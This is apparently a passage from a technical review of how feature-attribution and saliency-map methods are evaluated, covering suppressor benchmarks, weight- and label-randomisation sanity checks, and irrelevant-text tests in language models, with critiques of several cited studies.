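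Many methods failed this harder comparison. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the methods in the moving-shape and exclusive-or tasks. Maps were also usually worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise, as the suppressor explanation predicts. Classifiers with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different maps, and no method was best in every test.

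The filter's success partly reflects the design of the benchmark. The Laplace filter measures the curvature of brightness across pixels, which for a bump of a given height is inversely proportional to the square of its width. The smoothing width is 10 pixels for the background and 1.5 for the shapes, so at equal heights the shapes produce a response about 44 times as strong. The moving shapes were also easy to see, because the classifiers needed a strong signal to find them, and Clark and colleagues advise caution about the results for those shapes. An edge filter would perform worse if the shapes blended into the background. Still, the attribution methods did worse than the filter even though they had access to a trained classifier.

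Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) tested a correction called PatternLocal on the same benchmark in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. PatternLocal starts with a local linear approximation, such as LIME's, whose weights show how the model combines the pixels. It then converts those weights into a pattern that shows how the pixels vary with the signal. This reduced the importance assigned to suppressors and outperformed the other methods. However, they tuned the methods extensively using the benchmark's known answers, which an analyst with real photographs would not have.

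### Random labels and random weights

Checks of this kind became common in image classification after a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The researchers shuffled the training labels of a handwritten-digit dataset and a clothing dataset, then trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared these networks' importance maps with those from networks trained on the real labels, using the same test images.

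To pass this test, the scores only have to change. They don't have to be near zero, as they did in the random-label simulations in earlier sections, because a network that has memorised its labels does use the pixels. A companion test replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and the map must again change.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. When the weights were randomised, their signed scores almost immediately stopped correlating with the originals, but their absolute scores stayed similar, and the object's outline remained visible.

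Multiplying by the pixel value is enough to make two maps correlate in their absolute scores but not in their signed scores. Suppose that a fifth of an image's pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, roughly as in an image of a handwritten digit. Multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps whose signed scores have a rank correlation of zero on average. Their absolute scores have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both maps are zero at the same four fifths of the pixels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a matching pattern in networks trained on digit images with random labels. Versions of the attribution methods that multiply by the input kept the shape of the digit, while versions without this step gave maps that looked random.

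The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst keeps the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which Integrated Gradients passes the weight test when the scores keep their signs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses absolute values for one of its comparisons because sign conventions may differ between the two maps.

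The choice of images can also affect the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a digit is the only thing in its picture, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight it. They paired photographs so that only one determined the label, for example an espresso beside a baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random but only the espresso after training, so it passed a kind of test it had previously failed. The maps are examples rather than averages over many images, but they are enough to show that the earlier failure wasn't due to the method alone.

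*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) placed two pictures of digits side by side, trained a network on the left digit, and then retrained only its last layer for a task that depended on the right one. Integrated Gradients still marked many features on the left as important, although the left digit was independent of the new label. These scores may well be correct about the network, because the retrained layer had to work with features that the earlier layers had learned for the old task.

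Binder and colleagues also point out that a map of pure noise passes the weight test with an almost perfect score, since two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradients in the weight test but better when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted patches and measured the effect on the output.

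The second problem is that an accurate map shouldn't change completely when an analyst randomises a network's upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't either, whatever their weights. The pixel should therefore score zero both before and after, which makes the two maps similar. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer can even leave the outputs themselves strongly correlated with the originals.

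*GNN-VIEW* (2026) measured how similar the attribution maps of random weather-forecasting models are to one another, using Integrated Gradients and several random seeds. The trained model's maps were less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. This comparison is more informative than a single correlation because it includes the similarity to expect when neither model has learned anything. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also recommends several randomisation runs, in case two maps are similar by chance.

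Passing a randomisation check remains weak evidence. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scored parts of bird photographs before and after randomising the class prototypes, the learned patterns that its network compares with each image. Accuracy fell from 92% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell from 1 to 0. This shows that the scores depend on what the network learned, but a set of random numbers would have produced the same correlation. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

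### Irrelevant text in language models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to text in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They built 2,000 passages that each begin with part of a story, continue with a science text and end with a question about the science, so the story is irrelevant to the answer. A language model answers the question, and each attribution method scores the tokens for their contribution to the first token of the answer. Two other language models marked the tokens in the science text that support the answer.

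Each method's score is the share of importance it gave the supporting tokens minus the share it gave the story. Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 across four language models, and a method based on attention weights scored between −0.39 and −0.52. The paper's own method, HETA, scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

Those last figures can't be right as described, because the shares in a passage add up to 1 and the difference between two of them can't exceed 1. Four other methods in the table also have scores above 2. Some undisclosed rescaling may explain this, but the sizes of the scores have no clear meaning unless the rescaling is known.

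The negative scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the paper doesn't compare them with a null model. As described in the paper's text, the measure counts the whole story but only the marked part of the science text. In the paper's example, the story has 15 words and the science text has 13. If four of those 13 were marked, a method that gave every word equal importance would score (4 − 15)/28, or −0.39. A score of −0.34 may therefore mean only that Integrated Gradients can't distinguish the two texts, so it doesn't show that the method favors the story.

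Two changes would make the experiment much more useful. The story always comes first, so any preference for early tokens looks like a preference for irrelevant ones. Reversing the order in half of the passages would separate the two. Deleting the story and measuring the change in the answer's probability would show whether the language model uses the story, which it might do even though the story is independent of the question.

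*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a protocol for the positive control in text classifiers. The experimenter inserts a token that determines the label into some of the training texts, confirms from the classifier's accuracy that it has learned the shortcut, and checks whether each attribution method ranks that token first. Inserting a second token equally often, but independently of the label, would add the condition that proved informative with watermarks. The gap between the two tokens' scores would measure how well a method distinguishes a token that predicts the label from one that is merely present.
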